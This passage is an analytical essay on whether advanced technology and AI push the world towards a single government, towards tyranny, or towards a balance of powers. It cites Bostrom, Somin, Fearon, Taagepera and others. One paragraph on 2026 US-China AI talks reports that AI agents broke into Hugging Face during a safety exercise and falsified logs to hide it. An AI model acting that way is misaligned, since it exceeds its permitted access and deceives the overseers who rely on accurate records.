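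- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that this destructive minority includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. If each of them could destroy a city, the threat of punishment would not stop them, and police who caught 99 per cent of them in advance would still miss about 80.

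He therefore considers how far surveillance could go. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world's population for less than 1 per cent of global output.

If a new weapon guaranteed victory to whichever side struck first, each government would have a strong reason to strike, and surveillance of its own citizens would not change that. Bostrom argues that only effective global governance could reliably remove this danger. A plague that any biology student could make would call for both global governance and surveillance within every country. A global institution would have to compel any country that refused the surveillance, even one that refused because its constitution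 protected privacy.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not recommend a world government on balance, and he notes that despots could use the same surveillance to prevent rebellion.

Bostrom's argument concerns what safety might require. It becomes a prediction only if we assume that frightened people would demand these measures and get them. Bostrom gives some reason to think so. He expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

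The investor Peter Thiel argued in lectures and interviews in 2025 that fear of catastrophic technology leads to a one-world state. This could happen whether or not the dangers are real, because people hand over power based on what they believe, and the new authority might remain after the alarm had passed. However, his argument does not show that no catastrophic technology will be discovered. If one is, a world that refused to centralise for fear of tyranny might lose its cities.

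History only partly supports the idea that fear unites the world. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, as Bostrom pointed out, but neither took control of the great powers' armed forces. The destruction of Hiroshima did not lead to the international authority that Russell wanted. Jebari and Adler observe that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment, closed borders and withheld important data.

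In these cases fear mostly strengthened national governments, which already had police and money. The law professor Ilya Somin, in an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes something similar inside federations, where central governments use crises to expand their powers. A century of such fear might therefore produce many surveillance states before it produced a world state. Once a world government existed, each new crisis could expand its powers in the same way.

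### No exit and no rival example

Somin thinks a world government is highly unlikely any time soon, but he has written one of the fullest accounts of why it would be dangerous. His main objection is that nobody could leave it. He is not a nationalist, and supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders.

Somin calls emigration "foot voting". A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy. People choosing where to live have good reason to learn about their options, because they will get what they choose. Emigration has also saved millions of people from bad governments. Under a world government, people would have nowhere to emigrate to, and voters would have to judge policies for a whole planet when many know little about their own country's policies.

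A world government would also lack the checks that rival states provide. Governments now compete for investment and skilled workers, which limits how badly they can treat investors and workers. Foreign armies overthrew Nazi Germany. The example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and the democratisation of Spain and Portugal probably encouraged similar changes in Latin America.

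Most of this explains why a world tyranny would persist, and less of it explains why one would arise. A simple model separates the two. Let b be the chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship in any given year, and r the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy again. In the long run, the government will be a dictatorship for a fraction b / (b + r) of the time. If b is 1 per cent and r is 2 per cent, that is a third of the time. If the loss of rivals and refuges reduced r to 0.1 per cent and left b unchanged, it would be 91 per cent. (All these values are imaginary.)

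Somin also uses a 1 per cent yearly risk of dictatorship to show how small dangers accumulate. At that rate, a democratic world government would have about a 37 per cent chance of staying democratic for a century (0.99 to the power of 100), and therefore about a 63 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in that time. His essay gives 37 per cent as the chance of dictatorship, which understates his case.

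The true risk might be far lower. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) uses historical data to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States and finds it extremely small. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, reports that economic development protects multiparty government, and that democracies have survived backsliding more often than they have collapsed. At a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent, a democracy would have about a 5 per cent chance of breaking down in a century.

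Somin argues that a world government formed in the next few decades would not have such good odds. Most of its citizens would have lived in a democracy only briefly or not at all, and he compares the world's average level of political development to that of Germany in 1933 or Russia in 1917. This objection would be much weaker if the world unified after the rest of it had grown rich. But even the reassuring evidence comes from countries that had democratic neighbours and allies, which a world government would not have.

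Somin puts the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two at "far less than 50 percent", even if a world government were established. He still opposes taking the risk because the result would be catastrophic and, as the economist Bryan Caplan has also argued, could last a very long time. His figure excludes less extreme dictatorships, which would still be tyrannies if most people suffered under them and could not remove them.

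### Formation by conquest

A world government would be much more likely to be tyrannical if it arose by force. Members of a voluntary federation can demand elections, courts and limits on taxation before they join. A conqueror need not accept any of these, and it already has an army and intelligence services that are good at breaking resistance. It would also have reason to keep them, since many of its new subjects would want their independence back.

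The same applies, in a milder form, to a group that wins through technology without fighting. If AI could give a group such a lead, and the group meant to stop everyone else from catching up, it would have to inspect their laboratories and restrict their research for as long as the lead mattered. It would decide what they could build, even if it left their schools and local elections alone.

Conquest does not always lead to tyranny. After 1945 the United States and its allies occupied Japan and western Germany, and both became lasting democracies. But most of the occupiers were democracies themselves, and rivalry with the Soviet Union gave them a strong reason to win the friendship of the people they had defeated. A world conqueror would have no rival, and so would lack that reason.

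Wendt's claim that an empire would break up is the best reply to this worry. It assumes that repression stays expensive and that the victims can eventually revolt, and Wendt admits that unequal regimes have sometimes lasted for long periods. Cheap surveillance and automated weapons would make repression less expensive, and a conqueror that had used advanced technology to take over the world would probably have both. His reply is therefore weakest for an empire founded this way, which is the case that matters most.

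### Rulers who no longer need their subjects

For most of the five thousand years since states first appeared, nearly all of them were dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, and this may be because rulers and the rich depended unusually heavily on ordinary people during that time.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have developed an influential theory of this kind. Elites resist democracy when they expect voters to take their wealth, and they give way when refusing looks more dangerous than agreeing. In farming societies most elite wealth was land, which a popular government could divide among the poor. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also need educated workers, so they benefit from some things voters want, such as public schools. Industrialisation also brought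 people together in cities, where they could form threatening crowds. Workers could strike, and states came to rely on mass armies whose conscripts could refuse to fight.

Full automation could undo much of this. If machines did all the work, a strike would cost the owners nothing. If machines also did the fighting and policing, rulers could suppress a protest without asking soldiers to fire on their neighbours. Paying for schools would no longer make the rich richer. Many people might depend on welfare payments and want a much larger share of the wealth, so elites would see elections as a greater threat, and they could abolish them at less risk.

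This argument relies on a theory that is hard to confirm and that leaves out culture, which has clearly mattered in many countries. If the theory is broadly right, it gives a serious reason to expect tyranny. But it applies to every automated state, so it makes tyranny more likely in a world of many powers as well as under a world government. A world government would make the problem worse mainly because people would have no free country to flee to.

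The risk of tyranny also depends on the order of events. If an elected world government controlled the automated police before people lost their economic bargaining power, a would-be ruler would first have to take control of the police from that government. That could be harder than refusing to grant rights that people had never had.

### A limited and democratic federation

Supporters of world government reply that it need not look like a huge national state. Under Wendt's definition, local communities could continue to run their own economies and cultures. National armies could survive and carry out operations for the world authority, and many people could share in its decisions without a single leader. He thinks the European Union already nearly meets the definition on a regional scale.

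The main weakness of such a federation would be the distance between citizens and government. Wendt answers that large democracies have already partly solved this problem through elected representatives and local government. He adds that the present system is less accountable than it seems, because a powerful state can kill foreigners who have no vote in it and no court to appeal to.

Somin doubts that the limits would hold. The central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, and politicians often defend local autonomy only while it suits their party. But all three are still democracies, so his examples show that federations tend to centralise, not that they tend towards tyranny.

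Deudney proposes a stricter arrangement. As Jebari and Adler describe it, states would continue to exist, but nobody could use the most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agreed. If there are five authorities, and a would-be tyrant has an independent one-in-five chance of winning over each, he will win over all five about once in 3,000 attempts. The real protection would be weaker, because a popular movement or a sudden crisis might sway several authorities at once. The rule would also obstruct legitimate action. If each authority has an 80 per cent chance of approving a necessary operation, all five will approve it only about a third of the time.

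How much obstruction a federation can tolerate depends on the danger it exists to prevent. It might need to inspect only missile bases and weapons plants to stop states from attacking one another, but it would have to watch everybody to stop individuals from destroying cities with a battery and some glass.

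## The view that both can be avoided by agreement, defence and liberal institutions

People who hope to avoid both bad outcomes want more countries to have relations like those between Norway and Sweden, which have no common government but don't prepare for war with each other. A world of many powers has no world government to become tyrannical, and it can avoid a competitive dystopia if the powers limit their competition. This view relies on agreements between the powers and strong defences, two of Assadi's three conditions, and on institutions inside each country that keep rulers and businesses in check.

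### Why rivals fight when they could bargain

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops sensible leaders from finding it.

In his model, two states, A and B, disagree about how to divide something, such as territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The war costs A cA and B cB, measured as fractions of the territory's total value. A can therefore expect p − cA from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. Both do better from a settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB.

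Suppose the territory is worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of victory, and fighting would lose A 10 and B 15, whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 75 is better for both than war. A's expected gain from war therefore doesn't explain why A would start one, because A could gain more by settling.

Fearon gives two main reasons why states may fail to settle. The table applies them to the same dispute.

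| | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both expect A to win with a 60% chance** | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| **B has a secret weapon and expects to win with a 70% chance** | 50 | 55 | 105 |
| **A has grown stronger and would win with an 80% chance** | 70 | 5 | 75 |

The second row shows the effect of private information. Together, the two sides now want more than there is to share. B could solve the problem by showing A the weapon, but then A could prepare against it. B could instead announce that it has one, but a state with no secret weapon would say the same thing to get a better deal, so A has little reason to believe it. Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain war, since states can talk to each other. The explanation also requires that they have a reason to hide or exaggerate their strength.

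The third row shows a commitment problem. Suppose both sides agree on the odds and A takes 60 of the 100. The new territory makes A stronger, so A returns and demands 80. That would leave B with 20, less than the 25 it could expect from fighting at the start. If B foresees this and expects the second settlement to last, it fights immediately. Both would be better off if A could bind itself to stop at 60.

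Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, which can make bargaining break down. A state that expects its rival to pull far ahead may attack while it still has a chance of winning. Fast technological change is therefore dangerous even if the new technology is not a weapon.

The model treats each state as a single rational actor. Fearon deliberately set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. He also doubted that many disputes are over things that can't be divided, since states can settle them by paying each other, taking turns or drawing lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

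### Agreements without a ruler

A world government could deal with the commitment problem by punishing states that broke their promises. Assadi points out that smaller groups have managed without such an authority. His main example comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, pastures and water.

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, agreed to limit the number of fishing licences. They divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that nobody interfered with anyone else's catch. Each licensed fisher drew a place by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers policed the scheme themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who found another boat in his place knew at once who was cheating.

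Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have managed common land in similar ways for centuries, so such agreements can last. But a fisher who cheats gains only a day's catch and has to face his neighbours the next morning, whereas a state that cheats on an arms treaty may hide the work for years and become strong enough to ignore complaints. The fishers of Alanya also had the Turkish state to stop armed outsiders from seizing the harbour.

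The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test, because its members are sovereign states. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which made refusing to join expensive. Rich countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years.

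The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, had several advantages that an arms agreement would lack. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes soon became available, and anyone could detect cheating by measuring the air. Giving up the chemicals also didn't weaken any country relative to its rivals. The treaty shows that nearly 200 governments can solve a global problem together, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up something that wins wars.

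### Technologies that could make promises believable

Assadi considers how technology might reduce both obstacles in Fearon's model. One possibility is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States may find it hard to prove, without giving away information that would help an attacker, that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack. A future version of this method might let it prove that fact alone. However, such a proof can only show that a statement follows from certain data, so somebody would still have to check that the data matched the real weapons.

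Reliable lie detectors would also help, by letting leaders show how determined they were, though existing ones do not work well. AI advisers might prevent plain mistakes, such as the belief of several governments in 1914 that they were starting a limited war. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident which effect will be greater.

Escrow, an old commercial device, might solve the commitment problem. Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit a large sum with a third party and lose it if they break the treaty. Peace treaties could work the same way. In the example above, A gains 20 by breaking its promise, so a deposit worth more than 20 would make the promise believable. The third party would have to be safe from both sides. Cryptographic escrow services might eventually hold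 the deposit without a bank or a court, though at present their users are mostly criminals. A deposit would not restrain a state that expected to conquer the world, because it would expect to get its money back.

Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement by themselves. Each side would need to be sure the other had not tampered with the design, which may be difficult even when experts can read all of the robots' code.

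The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers for code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. In 2015, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers. They imagined two states that had agreed to inspect each other's warheads before dismantling them. To protect military secrets, a program would compare each object with a trusted example and report only whether they matched. The winning entry could make the program accept objects containing very little nuclear material. A state could have used it to get credit for destroying fake warheads while keeping the real ones.

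Some writers expect AGI systems to avoid these difficulties by showing one another their code. This might work if the code made their intentions clear. But today's leading AI systems are huge networks of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program. Assadi notes that future systems might understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

Better ways of making binding commitments would also make threats more dangerous. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, suggests in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that superintelligent systems could make unbreakable contracts possible, allowing groups with very different values to make large bargains. One group might take our galaxy and fill it with ordinary human happiness, while another took distant galaxies for a project that most people would find strange. But a group could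 also bind itself to carry out a threat. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over their property. Forethought warns that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value.

Wealth may do more for peace than any of these inventions. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that as people grow richer there is more to steal, which encourages conflict, but they want it less, which discourages it. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds one point to a person's satisfaction, and attacking an equally rich neighbour offers a 90 per cent chance of doubling one's wealth and a 10 per cent chance of death, which counts as zero points. A poor person with 3 points can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from attacking, so he attacks. Someone about a thousand times richer has 13 points and can expect only 0.9 ×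 14 = 12.6, so he does not. As Assadi points out, this depends on how modern people happen to value wealth. Beings whose satisfaction doubled whenever their resources doubled would not become more peaceful by growing richer.

### The United States and China in 2026

The two leading AI powers have begun to test how much they can agree on. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, their governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue".

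The announcement followed several alarming incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If an agent did this to a Chinese hospital or an American power station, the government of that country could take it for an attack by the other.

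The incident channel could prevent a war from starting by mistake. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident, so the warning would be much more useful if it came with evidence the other side could check. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

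By November the two governments were still setting up the channel. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said then that they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to take the talks further in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi for the third time that year. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

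None of this commits either country to building AI more slowly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might be close to the most that current US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit.

Companies face a similar problem. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. A company can admit evaluators without losing much ground to its competitors, but one that slows down alone may fall behind.

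### Defence as an alternative to agreement

A community with strong enough defences does not have to rely on its rivals to keep their promises. This works only if technology favours defenders, which it might do at some levels of investment but not at others.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe used simple models of land invasions and attacks on software to study what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more. In both cases, extra spending helps attackers at first but helps defenders once the total is high enough.

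Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender has missed.

| Each side's chance of finding any given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

Better searching helps the attacker up to the halfway point, because the defender still misses many flaws. Past that point, the defender has usually already found whatever the attacker finds. AI that searches for flaws could therefore cause a dangerous period and then make software safer than it is today, provided people install the repairs and do not keep adding new flaws.

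The pattern may not hold for other weapons. Even in the last row, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the attacker has a usable flaw. A bank might accept that risk, but a country would not accept the same chance of losing a city to a missile.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) that people deliberately develop protective technologies faster than destructive ones. He called this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. His examples include vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read online. He prefers defences that do not depend on a central authority.

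Cleaning the air is a good example of defence. If each person with a new disease infects three others, the outbreak grows. If filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent 70 per cent of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. This does not require monitoring every biology student, so it partly answers Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance. It would not help against the easily made atomic bomb in his thought experiment, and a sufficiently contagious disease could still spread.

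In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin himself considered supplementing defence with an emergency system that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, advanced chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. Together, these bodies would have the power to shut down advanced chips, one of the most important powers of a world government, without being one themselves.

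Space might give defenders a more lasting advantage. An invader from another star has to bring its equipment across several light-years, while the defender has the resources of a whole solar system. Distance offers less protection against an attacker who only wants to destroy. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as 3,300 megatons of TNT, roughly 66 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. A settlement spread over thousands of small habitats might survive such attacks, but a single inhabited planet would be an easy target.

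Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can ever affect another. This should protect them perfectly from each other. He also describes how groups whose values would normally lose out could compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe, and then live as they wished.

The strategy requires people to give up present pleasures for a reward in the very distant future, and to want the same things after competing as they did before. Isolation would not end competition within each group of galaxies, and the hasty settlers in Hanson's model would already have had billions of years to take most of the territory.

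Strong defences protect bad governments as well as good ones. Foreign armies defeated Hitler, and a dictator whom no foreign army can defeat is safer than he was. A world of states that cannot be conquered might avoid both a world government and a competitive dystopia while most people lived under local tyrants, much as Orwell expected. How good such a world would be depends on how each state governs its own people.

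### Markets and democracy in the far future

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), argue that liberalism, meaning a market economy under democratic government, is the best system even for a civilisation spread across many planets. They imagine a loose federation in which local communities make most of the rules and the widest levels of government have the fewest powers. People on different planets could live very differently as long as they all accepted a few common principles.

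Goldstein and Salib compare people who fear the long-run future to Karl Marx. Marx saw correctly that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated wealth. He projected these trends forward, expected a crisis and called for a new kind of society. But wages are now far higher than in his time, and political power is more widely shared. Goldstein and Salib think this happened because markets found new uses for workers and voters demanded welfare states. Nobody could have predicted the details, such as that a coal miner's descendant would work as an ultrasound technician.

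The comparison is a useful warning against extending one trend while holding everything else fixed. But Marx's prediction may have failed partly because employers and governments still needed ordinary people. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, a similar prediction might come true.

Their first argument for markets is that prices reveal much of the information an economy depends on. People often cannot put what they know into words, but they show it when prices make them choose. An AI planner could process more data than Soviet planners did, but it might still lack the information that people reveal only when they buy and sell. Markets also direct resources to the people who will pay most for them, and they reward invention.

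Other writers worry that whoever reaches the resources of space first will own them forever. Goldstein and Salib reply that the first owner often does not keep control. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once dominated the American oil business, but it does not dominate the world today. Owners sell, rivals invent substitutes, and governments can break up a monopoly. But if a company or a state controlled most of the solar system, there might be no government strong enough to break it up.

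Proponents of this view make several arguments for democracy, one of which concerns how leaders stay in power. In a country of 1,000 people whose government has 1,000 coins to spend, a dictator who needs ten supporters can give each of them 100 coins, but an elected leader who needs 501 votes can give each supporter only about two. If the same money would buy a clean water supply worth five coins to every citizen, the elected leader does better by building it, while the dictator does better by paying his supporters. Space travel and AI do not obviously change this calculation.

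Democracy also lets people correct mistakes. Voters may not know which policy is best, but they can usually tell when things are going badly and vote the government out. This would matter more if the future were more uncertain and rulers might live for thousands of years. Elections and individual rights also help people with different values live together, which could become harder if society included enhanced humans and many kinds of AI. Goldstein and Salib admit that one traditional argument for democracy would weaken if technology made individual predictions very accurate, because governments would have less need to combine the judgements of millions of voters.

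Goldstein and Salib also reply to the fear that automation will leave governments free to ignore their citizens. People often compare an automated state to an oil kingdom, which can fund itself without taxing anybody. Goldstein and Salib answer that private citizens could own the AI systems, so the government would still depend on them for revenue. If one company owned everything, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. Both answers depend on a government that still obeys elections. Neither answer covers what would stop a ruler with loyal automated police from cancelling the next one. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI systems might have their own goals and demand concessions, or that citizens might have powerful new weapons, but neither prospect is very reassuring.

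Letting AI systems vote would create another problem, because a rich person might be able to produce a million AI voters who all shared that person's politics. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country could deny the vote to AI systems that simply serve their owners, cap the total share of AI votes, or limit how fast AI systems reproduce. But a limit on reproduction would give an advantage to countries without one. A liberal country could keep it safely only if its rivals adopted the same limit or its defences were strong enough to protect it even if it fell behind.

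Goldstein and Salib compare liberalism with a plan in which a few good people seize power and rule indefinitely, though they do not claim that liberalism would produce the best possible future. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan has a 20 per cent chance of success, and would achieve half of the best possible value if it succeeded and none if it failed. Its expected value is then 10 per cent of the best possible, so a liberal society certain to achieve 45 per cent would be a far better choice. Someone might therefore reject even a well-intentioned world dictatorship.

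### Two centuries of evidence

Liberal societies have survived industrialisation, two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons. This is an impressive record, but it covers only about 200 years.

Such a record can settle little about how long liberalism will last. A simple model treats liberalism as a single system that either survives or collapses. If its risk of collapse is 0.5 per cent a year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk is 0.01 per cent a year, the chance is 98 per cent. Two centuries of survival therefore favour the lower estimate by less than three to one. Yet over 10,000 years, liberalism would almost certainly collapse at the higher risk, but would still have a 37 per cent chance of surviving at the lower one.

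The reasons for liberalism's success may also be temporary. Forethought offers three explanations for the spread of liberal values. Luck may have played a part, since Germany or the Soviet Union might have spread different values if they had won their struggles. Liberal societies may have prospered because they suited an industrial economy that needed human workers. Or countries may have copied one another to trade more easily and avoid war. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect liberal values to keep spreading once machines do most of the work.

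Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions would need to change, perhaps radically. Their best evidence is that such institutions have changed before, often in ways nobody planned. In 1900, women could not vote in national elections in most countries, and few governments provided much of a welfare state. But those reforms took decades, and a government would have far less time to adapt if AI changed its economy and army within a few years.

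## Whether political history points towards a single state

Agreements between powers, strong defences and competition between liberal countries all require a world with more than one power. Yet over the past few thousand years the number of independent political units has fallen from hundreds of thousands to about two hundred. If it keeps falling until only one remains, a world of many powers is temporary. Bostrom and Wendt both see this trend as pointing towards a world government, and several researchers have tried to calculate when a single state would emerge.

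### Counting villages and states

In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at around half a million in about 1500 BC. Most were villages that no outside chief controlled. Villages kept growing and splitting, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones appeared. By 2005 there were 193 states.

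Carneiro attributed the merging of villages into larger political units to war in places the losers could not leave. In Amazonia, where he did fieldwork, a village that lost a war could move away and clear a new piece of forest. On the coast of Peru, villages lay in narrow river valleys shut in by desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit. The winners came to rule several villages, strong chiefdoms conquered weak ones, and some valleys came under a single kingdom.

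On this theory, the pressure to merge should be strong today, because states claim nearly all habitable land and a defeated people has no empty land to move to. But a nuclear power can destroy a state that defeats it, which a defeated village in Peru could not do to the village that had beaten it.

Carneiro called the trend irresistible, though he expected a world state to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) reports a bolder projection that Carneiro made in 1978. He estimated that the number of political units had peaked at 600,000 around 1000 BC and projected that it would fall to one by about 2300.

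To reach a single state by 2300, the number of political units would have to fall much faster than it has so far. Between 1000 BC and 2005 it fell from 600,000 to 193, an average of 0.27 per cent a year. At that rate it would reach one around the year 3970. Reaching one by 2300 would require a fall of about 1.8 per cent a year from 2005 onwards, more than six times as fast. If the average rate is calculated from Carneiro's later estimate of half a million units in 1500 BC, the number would reach one around 4350.

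### Measuring size

A simple count gives Monaco the same weight as China. Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, used a measure called the effective number, which gives large states more weight:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one state's share of the world's land or people. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, the squares of their shares add up to 0.333, and the effective number is 1/0.333, or about 3. Tiny states hardly affect the result, which helps because historians often know little about them. Taagepera took areas mainly from historical atlases, counting each coloured patch as a state, and relied heavily on one published set of estimates for past populations.

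Measured by area, the effective number of states fell from perhaps a million just before 3000 BC to 24 in 1995. It dropped sharply around 3000 BC, when Egypt formed, and again around 600 BC, when the Persian empire learned to govern distant provinces using relays of messengers and to keep its governors from becoming independent princes. A third drop probably began between 1600 and 1800. The compass, and later the telegraph, helped European states hold overseas empires. The British Empire at its peak in the 1920s covered more than a quarter of the world's land outside Antarctica, and the effective number reached 9, its lowest.

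The curve that best fits these data is

N = 1,300 × e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. The effective number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around 3800. Actual values have strayed from the curve by a factor of up to ten in either direction, so Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear, even briefly, before about 2600.

The curve for population is N = 31 × e^(−0.0008t), which reaches one around 4300. It accounts for 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 90 per cent for area. A world state would have all the land and all the people, so the two curves should reach one at the same time. Taagepera found two curves, close to the best-fitting ones, that both reach one at about the year 4000. Changing the yearly rate of decline for area from 0.0019 to 0.0018 was enough to move its date by two centuries.

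Population is arguably a better guide to power than area, because a state can double its area by claiming desert or tundra. It also gives much weaker support for a continuing trend. The effective number by population had already fallen to about 5 around AD 100. It was about 5 again after 1800, but by 1995 it had risen to 15, more than twice the value on the fitted curve. China accounts for much of this rise, because its present territory held 37 per cent of humanity in 1800 but 21 per cent in 1995. Measured by population, the world became more unified for three thousand years until about AD 100 and has fluctuated since.

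### How far the dates move

In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (2004), Peregrine, Ember and Ember coded the political integration of 289 archaeological traditions from the past 12,000 years. They fitted a quadratic curve to the data and concluded that a world state would probably exist by the year 5000.

*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) updates the effective numbers. A companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024), tracks the share of the world held by the largest state alone. The table also includes two early projections, by Raoul Naroll and by a researcher named Marano, that Taagepera's 1997 article describes.

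| Study | What it measured | Projected date of a world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Historical empires | Even chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration | By 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
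| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Share held by the largest state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |

Naroll assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up 24 years later, and Russia, its largest successor, is about a quarter smaller.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive such dates are to the choice of end points. Suppose the effective number by area falls by a constant percentage each year between one ancient value and one recent value, and then keeps falling at that rate.

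| Effective number in 3000 BC | Recent value | Year in which it reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9, in 1925 | 2860 |
| 1,000,000 | 24, in 1995 | 3490 |
| 100,000 | 24, in 1995 | 3900 |

Seventy years of imperial collapse delay the projected world state by more than six hundred years. The projection depends nearly as much on the number of independent groups in ancient times, which has to be estimated. Taagepera arrived at a million by assuming that each group controlled about 100 square kilometres. If each had controlled ten times as much land, the number would fall to about 100,000, though he thought groups that large were unlikely.

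None of these researchers had a tested theory of why the numbers should fall at a steady rate. For that reason, Taagepera called his extrapolation highly speculative, and Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions". Their safest conclusion is that, on past trends, a world state is highly unlikely much before the year 3000. Even this holds only if nothing speeds the process up, as the telegraph once did.

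### The growing number of states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of that growth came from existing states joining late, as Switzerland did in 2002, but the end of the European empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia created more than a hundred new states.

*Global State Formation*, a paper from the University of California, Riverside, argues that decolonisation has partly masked the long trend. It points out that each leading power has still been larger than the last, from the Netherlands to Britain to the United States. But a leading power does not govern the other states, so this growth does not bring them under one government. The trend may also have ended, because no existing state is large enough to replace a declining United States, according to a related paper, *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global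 Democracy*.

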